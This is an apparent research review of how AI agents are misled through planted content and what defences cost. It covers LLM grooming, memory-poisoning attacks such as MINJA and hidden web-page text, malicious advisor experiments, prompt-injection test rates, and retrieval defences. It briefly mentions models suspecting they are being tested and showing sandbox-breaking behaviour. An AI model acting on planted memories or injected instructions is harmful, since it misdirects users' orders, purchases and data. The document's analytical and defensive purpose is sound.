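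The gap between 33% and 5% is also hard to interpret. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But their audit left out six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots and added three questions that reputable media had already covered well. Their 416 answers also come from only 13 questions, and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time, so the effective sample is smaller than 416.

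A few simple tests would separate the two explanations better.

| Test | If the claim is in the weights | If the claim comes from a live search |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search | The false answer remains | The false answer disappears |
| Use a model whose training ended before the claim appeared | The false answer disappears | The false answer remains while search is on |
| Add a reliable article to the search results | The model may still repeat the claim | The model should usually correct itself |

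Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces and didn't make these comparisons. With an open training dataset, researchers could also train one model with the Pravda articles and another without them.

Later evidence has mostly made the two sides harder to separate. In November 2025, an author at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried some of NewsGuard's prompts. ChatGPT and Copilot called two of the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. The author calls the test anecdotal, and it may show only that fact-checkers had filled the data void by then. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that surface Russian state media, describes grooming itself as an attempt to target data voids. Lawfare also argues that a false story can saturate fringe websites and then reach AI systems through a data void.

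McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's audit, now defines grooming as mass publication that becomes part of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize". Under this definition, the same answer can result from both grooming and a data void. Alyukov and colleagues object that Pravda translates material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, while someone trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche topics. This is a reasonable argument that Pravda does not intend to target voids, but anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill some by accident.

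Neither audit shows that Pravda changed any model's weights. The network did publish on a mass scale, and some chatbots cited it, but the audits counted answers to researchers' questions, not people misled by those answers. Alyukov and colleagues think ordinary users rarely see such answers, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject.

### How a false memory works

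An agent's long-term memory is a store of notes outside the model. Depending on the design, the agent saves summaries, individual facts, records of successful tasks or whole messages. It later searches the store for notes that resemble its current task and adds them to the model's context.

Suppose an attacker emails the brewery to say that its pump supplier has a new address for orders. The agent reads the email and saves a note in its memory that records the new address as a fact. If the note leaves out who sent the email, the agent loses the best reason to doubt the address. When the owner asks it to order a part weeks later, the agent finds the note, treats it as something it already knows and sends the order to the attacker.

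*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested attacks of this kind on five agent designs and four models. The attacker could send emails but had no access to the user's account or the agent's memory. The agents stored the planted content in about 98% of cases, and about 60% of the attacks later changed the agent's behaviour. Most of the attacks that failed therefore did so when the agent recalled the content or afterwards. The results don't isolate the effect of false facts, because some of the messages contained hidden instructions.

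A web page can start the same process. In a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, a travel assistant read a page with text that human visitors couldn't see. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* explains that a separate program extracted both the visible and the hidden text, so the model couldn't tell them apart. The assistant saved the name of a fake booking company and recommended it when the user later asked for help. The hidden text resembles a prompt injection, but a visible false statement could have the same effect if the agent saved it.

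In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a note favoring a risky tool in the memories of agents built on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then cleared the conversation and gave the agents ordinary tasks, so that only the memory could carry the preference over. The agents used the risky tool in 97–100% of these trials, and never used it when their memory was clean or held a harmless note. Explicit corrections from the user did not fix this behavior, because the note was still in memory.

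An agent should normally follow its user's saved preferences, because doing so makes it more useful. The agent's mistake is to save a stranger's preference as if it were the user's.

### MINJA and its critics

Some agents share one memory among all their users, which lets one user plant a record that misleads another. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack, MINJA, in which the attacker only asks questions and reads the answers.

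In a hospital, for example, an attacker might want questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under B. The agent follows the explanation and saves the question together with its own reasoning. The attacker repeats this with less of the explanation each time, until the memory contains a normal-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves this record as an example to follow.

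In 98.2% of attempts, the agents produced the malicious reasoning that the attacker wanted to save. The attack then succeeded on an average of 76.8% of the victims' questions, though the rate varied widely between tasks.

| Task | What the attacker swaps | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | One patient for another | GPT-4 | 57.0% |
| Health records | One medication for another | GPT-4 | 90.0% |
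| Online shopping | One product for another | GPT-4 | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | One product for another | GPT-4o | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | A right answer for a wrong one | GPT-4 | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | A right answer for a wrong one | GPT-4o | 68.9% |

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* attributes MINJA's results to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Those models come from a later paper that questions how well the attack would work in practice.

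Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the patient swap on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama. When the agent had six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.7% and 0%, respectively.

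For GPT-4o-mini, the reason is that the agent retrieved only three records per question, and the two correct ones about the patient could take two of those places. When the agent retrieved ten records and the attacker had planted more records, the attack's success rate rose again, to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama.

This shows that MINJA's average doesn't apply to every system, but it doesn't refute the attack. Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients, and their attacker planted two records in the main comparison, while Dong and colleagues used 15 attack questions per pair. To measure similarity, Dong and colleagues compared embeddings, while Sunil and colleagues counted the character edits needed to turn one question into another. A planted record that mentions a second patient's number scores poorly on the second measure.

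In the original study, Dong and colleagues also tested memories that weren't empty, by mixing their attacks with ordinary questions from other users. As the number of those questions rose from 25 to 100, success on the patient swap fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, which agrees with the critique. But success on the medication swap fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and the shopping attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time. Legitimate records evidently protect some tasks much better than others.

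Existing records probably help most when they concern the same subject as the attack. Sunil and colleagues expect real hospital systems to be safer because they may hold millions of records. But a new patient has no earlier records, and a brewery that has never bought a pump has no notes about pump suppliers. A planted note on such a subject would have little competition, however large the rest of the memory was.

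Torres and colleagues raise a different objection, that an outsider normally can't talk to someone else's agent. Dong and colleagues reply that shared memories are common and that, where memories are separate, an attacker could take over an account. An attacker is more likely to reach a small business's private assistant through an email or a web page.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

Companies have already tried to plant recommendations in the memory of people's AI assistants, which Microsoft (2026) calls AI recommendation poisoning. Microsoft examined web links from 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health, law and software, and one sold security products.

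The attempts typically used a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request included both a prompt for a summary and instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or, in some cases, to save whole passages of advertising. Tools for building such buttons are freely available, and their sellers advertise them as a way to grow a website's presence in AI answers.

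By the first section's definitions, this is a malicious instruction rather than an attack by content. Because the user clicked the button, the request also appears to come from them, so the assistant has more reason to obey it than a command on a web page. But the result is a lasting change in source authority. A note that a pump's maker is trustworthy can add weight to everything the maker publishes, so it can affect more decisions than a false claim about one pump.

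Microsoft's evidence shows that companies made these attempts, but it is much weaker on whether they worked. The researchers counted prompts, not altered memories or changed purchases. They showed a fictional website becoming a trusted source in an assistant's memory, but they say that success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, they could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Microsoft's own Copilot. The post's examples of harm are hypothetical, including a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on an assistant's biased advice and a small business that fails after putting its reserves into cryptocurrency.

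Many of the websites looked like those of legitimate businesses, and some had forums or comment sections. Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust such a site may also trust what strangers write there. An attacker could then benefit from a note that someone else planted.

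## Are more capable models better judges of what they read?

A good judge of information rejects what is false and accepts what is true, which psychologists call vigilance. A model can do one without the other. If it disbelieved every page, it would never believe a false one, but it would also learn nothing from accurate ones.

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages, of which 50 are false, and rejects 90% of the false pages and 10% of the accurate ones. It rejects 45 false pages and 95 accurate ones, so about two-thirds of the rejected pages are accurate (95/140). Of the 860 pages it keeps, only 5 are false.

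Catching all 50 false pages instead of 45 would barely change the share of honest pages among the rejects, but the share would fall a lot if the agent rejected 2% of honest pages instead of 10%, because it would then discard only 19 honest pages along with the 45 false ones. Even the original agent, which loses 95 honest pages to avoid 45 false ones, is worth using if believing a false page does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as losing an honest one.

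### Good and bad advice

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, measured both abilities by giving agents helpful or harmful advice on three kinds of task. In four web-navigation tasks, the agent followed links to find a safe download of a video game while avoiding real sites that carried viruses or scams. In ten shopping tasks, it had to pick the best of four listings for the same item, one of which was a real scam from an online marketplace. In ten coding tasks, it had to pick the only one of four proposed changes to a program that safely fixed a security flaw, without being able to run the code.

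GPT-5 acted as the advisor. It had the right answer and wrote a suggestion of one or two sentences at every step. The benevolent advisor argued for the right choice, while the malicious advisor argued against it or for a bad choice. The agent was told that the suggestions came from an external advisor, but not whether the advisor was benevolent or malicious. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved, averaged over the three kinds of task.

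| Model | No advice | Malicious advice | Benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 67.2% | 30.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9% | 23.3% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 46.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.7% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | 30.0% | 75.0% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice hurt every model in every kind of task. In the shopping tasks, it lowered the average to 21.7%, below the 25% an agent would get by picking a listing at random.

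Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 3 points from good advice but lost 42 to bad advice, so its tendency not to follow good suggestions didn't protect it from bad ones. With bad advice, it lost 10 points in coding, the smallest loss of any model, but its success rate in web navigation fell from 75% to zero.

The model ranking is unreliable because there were so few tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted bad advice best overall, but when the four web tasks are excluded, it solved 32.5% of the remaining tasks under malicious advice, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 45%.

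Robinson and colleagues conclude that a model's skill at a task has little to do with its vigilance. Across the 18 combinations of model and task type, the correlation between success without advice and success under malicious advice was 0.28, not statistically significant. But with only 18 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.2 to 0.7. The six models also had nearly the same average skill, so the study can't show whether a much more capable model would resist malicious advice better.

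Following the advisor wasn't necessarily foolish, either. Good advice added about 20 points on average and bad advice removed about 41. If m is the share of advisors who are malicious, listening to them pays on average when

19.9 × (1 − m) > 40.6 × m

which holds when m is below about 0.33. An agent might reasonably assume that an advisor mentioned in its own instructions is more trustworthy than that.

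### Weighing the advisor

To find out why the agents followed bad advice, Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful) to +1 (ideal). Harmful actions received −0.47 on average and helpful ones +0.54. The researchers infer that the models can evaluate advice but don't do so unprompted because they trust it too readily. The ratings were less useful in web navigation, where even the right step received only +0.05 on average.

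They then built a "vigilance harness", software that keeps the advisor's arguments away from the model's own decision. One call to the model extracts the action the advisor recommends. A second call rates that action without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. The harness combines the results using λ, its estimate of how useful the advisor is, which starts at 0.5. After a first rating of v, the published formulas reduce to

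λ = 0.5 + 0.25 × v × |v|

If the advisor and the model choose different actions, the harness follows the advisor only when λ is greater than τ, the model's estimated success rate without advice. Suppose τ is 0.71. An action rated 0.8 gives a λ of 0.66, so the harness keeps the model's choice. It follows the advisor only if the rating is above about 0.92. The shopping and coding tasks each involve a single decision, so trust in the advisor can't grow over later decisions.

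The researchers also tried simply warning the agent in the system prompt that the advice could be manipulative. The table compares both methods with an agent that ignores the advisor.

| Method | Solved under malicious advice | Solved under benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| Ignoring the advisor | 71.2% | 71.2% |

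Good advice added 20 points without the harness and less than 3 with it. These figures don't support Robinson and colleagues' claim that the harness largely retains the benefits of good advice. If half the advisors were malicious, an agent with the harness would solve 70.4% of tasks on average, slightly fewer than one that ignored all the advisors.

Fixing τ at 0.5, so that the harness follows the advisor whenever the rating is positive, worked much better in shopping and coding. The agents solved 57% of those tasks under malicious advice and 97% under benevolent advice, compared with 31% and 95% without the harness. This is a gain in vigilance, because the agents resisted malicious advice better and still benefited from good advice. But in web navigation, the same setting cut success under good advice from 83% to 33%, probably because the models rated so many safe steps as dangerous.

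### Training for both abilities

Developers can also try to train the model itself to be vigilant. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, the researchers generated several possible replies and continued the conversation from each one. A reply scored higher if it gave a correct answer or led to more correct answers later.

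They used these scores for direct preference optimisation, the training method that Song and colleagues used to create and weaken shop preferences. In the balanced version, half the examples rewarded a model for resisting a wrong answer and half for accepting a right one. Two other versions each trained only one of these abilities. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training | Adopts misinformation | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction |
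|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The first column comes from a separate test in which an adversary argued for a false answer over several rounds. Training only for resistance gave the best result on that test, but the resulting model accepted 13.7% of corrections, and in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer questions at all. The balanced model adopted a little more misinformation but was much better at telling when to change its answer.

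Balanced training also helped when models worked together. When a 70B model without this training debated a weaker 8B model, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the 70B model answered first, because the 8B model then had the first chance to change the other's answer. Balanced training removed most of this difference.

The method probably works less well on unfamiliar subjects. The probabilities a trained 8B model gave to the two competing answers were enough to predict, in about 96% of cases, whether it would switch. Favoring the answer the model finds more plausible is sensible for trivia, where that answer is usually right. But it gives little protection against a plausible lie about something the model has never encountered, and it could make the model reject surprising news that is true.

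### What developers test

Much of the evidence that newer models are better judges comes from tests of prompt injection. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

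*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol has a failure rate of just under 3% against instructions hidden in outside material. Not all recent models do so well. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in Gray Swan's public tracker, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

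Injection success rates from different tests are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

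Longer reasoning doesn't always help models resist injection attacks. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an article about the model's safety tests, reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in one injection benchmark succeeded 21.7% of the time with extended reasoning and 14.8% without it.

Prompt-injection tests measure only part of vigilance. The model should always ignore the planted command, so a model that ignored everything it read would get a perfect score for resistance. The tests don't show whether a model would believe a false claim that came without a command, or whether it would accept a true one.

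The developers' own summaries list tests for hidden instructions but not for false content. Anthropic lists the same three areas of agentic safety testing for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5: malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations that the model runs itself, and prompt injection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews each section of the system card for Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The review's headings include prompt injection and influence campaigns but not false or misleading sources. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) lists training against prompt injection among its safety measures.

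A test of false content could still appear under another name, for example in a section on honesty. The closest published result is in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of an earlier system card, which identifies accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. This weakness concerns whom the model believes about permissions, rather than about facts on a web page.

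For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports both how often the models respond safely to harmful user requests and how often they refuse acceptable ones. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of acceptable requests, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. An equivalent test of vigilance would report how often an agent accepts false pages and how often it rejects accurate ones.

Even that test might overstate how well a model resists false pages in ordinary use, because a model that suspects a test may doubt a planted page it would otherwise accept. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often said they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

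### Comparing like with like

The most useful evidence is Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 70B and 8B on the same material. Before any extra training, the 70B model kept a right answer 54.5% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the 8B model. The two accepted corrections at almost the same rate (61.5% and 59.2%), so the larger model was harder to mislead but about as easy to correct.

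But training mattered at least as much as size. After balanced training, the 8B model kept 61.7% of its right answers and accepted 60.2% of corrections, which gave it a slightly better overall score than the 70B model without that training.

Newer models also did better when Zhan and colleagues gave them search results that were half false. But this test measures only how well models resist false content. A model could score better by trusting search results less in general, and the study's small test of cautious wording showed that models sometimes reject true claims too.

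Other results don't favour larger models. In Schlichtkrull's simulated test, some smaller models did better than larger ones. Khan and colleagues found that larger models had stronger source preferences. More capable models may also check more sources, as they did in the experiments with invented substances, but this exposes them to more of what an attacker has published.

The Llama comparison is the only one here that measures both abilities in models of the same family, but it used trivia questions and models from 2024. It is some evidence that larger models can be better judges of claims on familiar subjects. We don't yet know whether the same is true of today's most capable agents when they read unfamiliar web pages.

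## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Many defences for agents try to stop untrusted text from acting as a command. Developers train models to recognise instructions in retrieved pages, or separate commands from data so that nothing on a page can change the agent's plan. Neither method stops an attack by content, because a false claim contains no command and can mislead the agent without changing its plan. Schlichtkrull writes that defences that separate commands from data do not cover attacks with no effect on the flow of data, and cites Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed one such defence.

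OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about "AI firewalls", programs that screen text before it reaches the agent. Attackers now write injections that read like ordinary office correspondence, and one such email from 2025 worked 50% of the time in testing. Catching an email like this is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often has to do it without knowing the context.

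### Checking claims and sources

Schlichtkrull argues that agents should check what they read, as professional fact-checkers do, and divides the work into five steps. The agent first chooses which claims to check, since every check takes time and money. For the brewery, it should check the five-year promise but not the colour of the casing. It then searches for evidence beyond the page, such as test reports or published fact-checks. It also investigates the source, for instance by finding out whether the maker pays the comparison site. Next, it decides whether to believe the claim, and it needs a rule for cases where it finds nothing or the evidence conflicts. Finally, it explains its decision to the user, who may notice a mistake.

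Schlichtkrull prepared 60 scenarios to measure how much such checks could help, ten each on finance, healthcare, law, politics, charity and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted the scenarios and he edited them for plausibility. In each one, a research agent had found a misleading document, and the model had to answer yes or no on whether to pass it on to the user. Some versions of the prompt added a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. The table shows the share of documents that some of the 19 models tested passed on.

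| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of all 19 | 87.7% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 4.7% |

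The source warning worked better than the fact-check for every model. Without either defence, 18 of the 19 models accepted all ten fraudulent charity appeals, while the average acceptance rates for finance and healthcare were between 70% and 75%. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected every health document but accepted every charity appeal. Charity fraud may be especially hard to check because people want to donate right after a disaster, before reliable evidence about the charity is online.

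Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings in advance, and all of them were correct. The experiment therefore shows how well models use a good check but not how often an agent would produce one. By his own account, the best fact-checking systems correctly verify 60–65% of real-world claims. Suppose that GPT-4.1 gets a correct refutation for 62.5% of false documents and no help with the rest. It would then pass on

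0.625 × 45% + 0.375 × 90% ≈ 62%

of them, compared with 45% in the experiment. This is a rough estimate, because the 60–65% figure covers true claims as well as false ones. It is also generous, because a checker that fails may endorse the false claim. Attackers can make that more likely by planting evidence where the checker will look. In a data void, the attacker's pages may be the only evidence it finds.

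The experiment also can't show whether the checks make models more discerning, because all 60 documents were attacks and Schlichtkrull reports no results for honest ones. For example, Llama 3.1 8B relayed nothing when it saw a source warning, which could reflect good judgement or a habit of rejecting anything with a warning. Attaching the same kind of warning to honest documents would help distinguish the two. If it is a habit, an attacker could exploit it by publishing criticism of an honest competitor for the agent's background check to turn into a warning.

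Telling the model to be careful takes far fewer resources, and Schlichtkrull tested this defence on Grok 3. The model relayed 91.7% of the documents with a generic prompt and 65.0% with its developer's published official prompt, which includes advice not to trust sources blindly. Removing the cautionary lines raised the rate only to 70.0%, a difference of three documents, so most of the improvement remained without them. The lines seemed to help more when the model also had a fact-check, lowering the rate from about a third to 23.3%.

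A full check requires extra searches and model calls for every claim the agent investigates. Schlichtkrull acknowledges the delay and expense, and notes that journalists often give cost as a reason for not using automated fact-checkers. Checking only the right claims would keep the cost down, but the experiment didn't test how to choose them.

### Blocking and filtering pages

Zhang and colleagues developed WARP, an attack through comments on popular pages. They tested defences against it that act before the agent reads a page, while it reads and after it has written its report.

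The simplest defence is to block user-generated content, which stops any attack that relies on the blocked platforms. The researchers excluded eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's searches and reran all 176 questions. The average report cited 12.9 sources instead of 14.9, because the system didn't search for replacements. The reports' average grade from a language model, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26, and a measure of how much the sources differed fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

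According to the abstract, blocking degrades the reports, but the measured loss is only about 1% of the score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their measures miss much of the damage, since the score mostly reflects how well the model writes. In the brewery example, an agent with forums blocked would never read the technician's warning about the seals, yet its report could still be fluent, relevant and well organised. The block list also doesn't cover small independent forums, so an attacker could post there instead.

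A more selective defence would use a language model to screen retrieved snippets individually. Screening only the user-generated snippets would add 7–11% to the three systems' model calls, and screening every snippet would add 33–61%. Zhang and colleagues calculated these figures but didn't measure how many planted snippets the screening would catch.

They did test statistical filters that need less computation, using 300 snippets with planted text and 300 ordinary ones of similar length. These filters flag text that a language model predicts unusually poorly, because some older attacks produced garbled passages. WARP's text was more predictable than ordinary forum posts, so the filters would tend to discard honest comments and keep the planted ones. Given one snippet of each kind, a filter that flagged predictable text instead would rate the planted one as more suspicious only 62–68% of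 the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would also penalise people who write smoothly.

Checking the finished report didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. Their average embedding similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the system. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80. This comparison is a little unfair because the clean pairs answered different questions, and two clean reports on the same question might be more alike. But one added recommendation hardly changes a long text, and a real defender wouldn't have a clean report to compare with.

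None of these tests included a search to check whether the recommended business exists. Such a search could expose an invented restaurant, but not a real one with bad food. An attacker could also create a website for the invented restaurant.

### Answering from each page separately

An agent normally reads all its search results together, which lets one planted passage affect how the model interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which prevents this. The model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages, and says so if it finds no answer there. A program then counts how many of these answers contain each keyword and keeps the keywords that appear in enough of them, so repeating a claim within a passage doesn't help an attacker. Finally, the model writes an answer from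 those keywords without seeing the passages again.

The method's advantage is that, for some questions, Xiang and colleagues could calculate the worst result an attacker could achieve with a limited number of passages, whatever those passages contained. On one set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and for 38% of the questions they could prove that the answer would stay correct under such an attack. Their evaluation mostly assumed one malicious passage in ten, and the models they tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, are now old.

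A simple vote shows how such a guarantee works. Suppose the brewery's agent asks how long the pump's seals last and gets ten passages, two of them planted. The true answer is two years, but the planted passages say five. They can add at most two votes to the false answer, so they can't change the result if the true answer leads by more than two votes among the honest passages.

| Case | Honest: two years | Honest: five years | Honest: no answer | Planted: five years | Final vote |
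|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pages mostly answer | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5–3, true answer wins |
| Half of the honest pages are silent | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3–3, tie |
| Nearly all are silent | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 1–2, false answer wins |
| Planted pages fill the results | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4–6, false answer wins |

In the third case, eight passages are honest and two are planted, but the attacker still wins because seven of the honest ones don't mention the seals. Xiang and colleagues state that, for the defence to work, honest passages with useful information have to outnumber malicious ones. It therefore works worst in data voids.

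A vote also counts copies as independent evidence, so five shops that repeat the maker's promise would outvote one technician even without an attacker. With recommendations, if ten pages each name a different restaurant, a vote with a high threshold removes the real restaurants along with the invented one.

### Newer ways to find a majority

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that counting keywords loses too much information. Their method also gets an answer from each page separately, but then uses a second model to test which answers contradict one another. It selects the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, favouring higher-ranked pages in a tie, and gives the full pages to the answering model.

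Their main proof allows an attacker to control up to a fifth of the pages, which would include two in ten, but it applies only when the number of pages is large and the second model rarely misses a contradiction between an honest page and a malicious one. Silent pages break the second condition. If they contradict no other page, the third case in the table has one consistent set of nine pages, with the two planted pages and the seven silent ones, and another of eight, with the single honest answer and the same seven. The method would choose the larger set, which contains the planted pages.

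The two teams also disagree about search rank. Shen and colleagues treat it as a sign of reliability because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation, while Xiang and colleagues don't rely on it because attackers can influence it. WARP supports the more cautious view, since a comment on a popular thread benefits from the thread's rank. Rank is probably more useful against a new page on an unknown website.

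*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of passages instead of single ones. It represents each combination as a vector and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the vectors. It then passes on a weighted average of the passages in the combination at the centre. On one dataset, with a fifth of the passages poisoned, the model gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time and the correct answer 71% of the time.

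The guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to be free of planted passages. With ten passages, two of them planted, 28 of the 45 pairs (62%) are clean, but only 56 of the 120 groups of three (47%) are, so the guarantee holds for pairs and not for groups of three. With three planted passages, it doesn't hold for pairs either, because only 21 of the 45 are clean. The guarantee also limits only how far an attacker can move the resulting vector, and a small movement doesn't ensure a correct answer.

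*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate, smaller model and removes the passages whose effect differs most from the majority's. The paper compares this method with earlier defences on three small models and three sets of 100 questions. Two of the earlier defences, Astute RAG and TrustRAG, also compare the passages with what the model already knows. The table averages the published results over the nine combinations of model and question set, where the PoisonedRAG attack planted one passage in ten.

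| Method | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Gives the planted answer | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76% | 50% | 43% | 0.5 |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 16% | 3.1 |
| Astute RAG | 75% | 69% | 16% | 2.5 |
| TrustRAG | 74% | 73% | 16% | 2.6 |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 67% | 6% | 1.0 |

RAGSentinel blocks the most planted answers, but it also loses six points of accuracy when nobody attacks. Let a be the share of questions under attack. On accuracy alone, RAGSentinel beats having no defence when

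69.9 × (1 − a) + 67.1 × a > 75.9 × (1 − a) + 50.0 × a

which holds when a is above about 0.26. For TrustRAG the threshold is about 0.06. Accuracy isn't everything, though, because an answer that an attacker chose may do more harm than an ordinary mistake. An agent that handles payments might reasonably accept RAGSentinel's lower accuracy, while one that answers trivia questions might not.

TrustRAG and Astute RAG partly rely on the model's prior knowledge, which is more useful for famous facts than for a new pump. Quan and colleagues avoid relying on it, and argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the smaller model's internal state that an attacker can't easily remove. But their method detects disagreement with the other passages, so if nine pages repeat a false promise and one technician contradicts it, the technician's post is the outlier. In their tests, the attacker's answer overtook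 the correct one once four or five of the ten passages were planted.

All these methods work on passages that the search has already returned. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes that a model gets no signal when the search fails to return the relevant evidence, and presents a way to find and repair blind spots in a search index before anyone uses it.

### What a known source proves

Provenance is a record of where a text came from. A digital signature, for example, can show that the holder of a certain key published a page and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures would help against some false claims of authority. If a testing institute signed its reports, an agent could reject an unsigned review attributed to it.

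A signature can't show that a statement is true. If the pump maker signs a false promise, the signature proves only that the maker made it. A signature may also identify the publisher but not the author. If a forum signs its pages, a page with a planted comment has a genuine signature, so the agent would still need to know who wrote each comment and whether that account has a record worth trusting.

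Provenance is more useful for tracing copies. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that several retrieved texts may derive from one article, and that a record of their origins lets a system check for a shared origin even when it can't judge the article's reliability. An agent could then count five copies of the maker's press release as one source.

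A record helps only if the model uses it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Schuster and colleagues showed that models respond to source labels, but that repetition can reverse the preference. The same review of training-free methods reports a test by Astute RAG's developers, who kept labels distinguishing retrieved passages from the model's own statements. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on one set of questions and fell by 0.7 on another, for an overall gain of 0.6 points. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which a model assessed how trustworthy the documents were before rewriting its answers. The model's score on a truthfulness test rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

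These gains are far smaller than the effect of Schlichtkrull's source warnings, which cut the average share of attacks passed on from 88% to 15%. The experiments differ in many ways, and ordinary questions leave less room for improvement than a set of 60 attacks. But his warnings also described what was wrong with the source, whereas a bare label leaves the model to decide whether the source is reliable.

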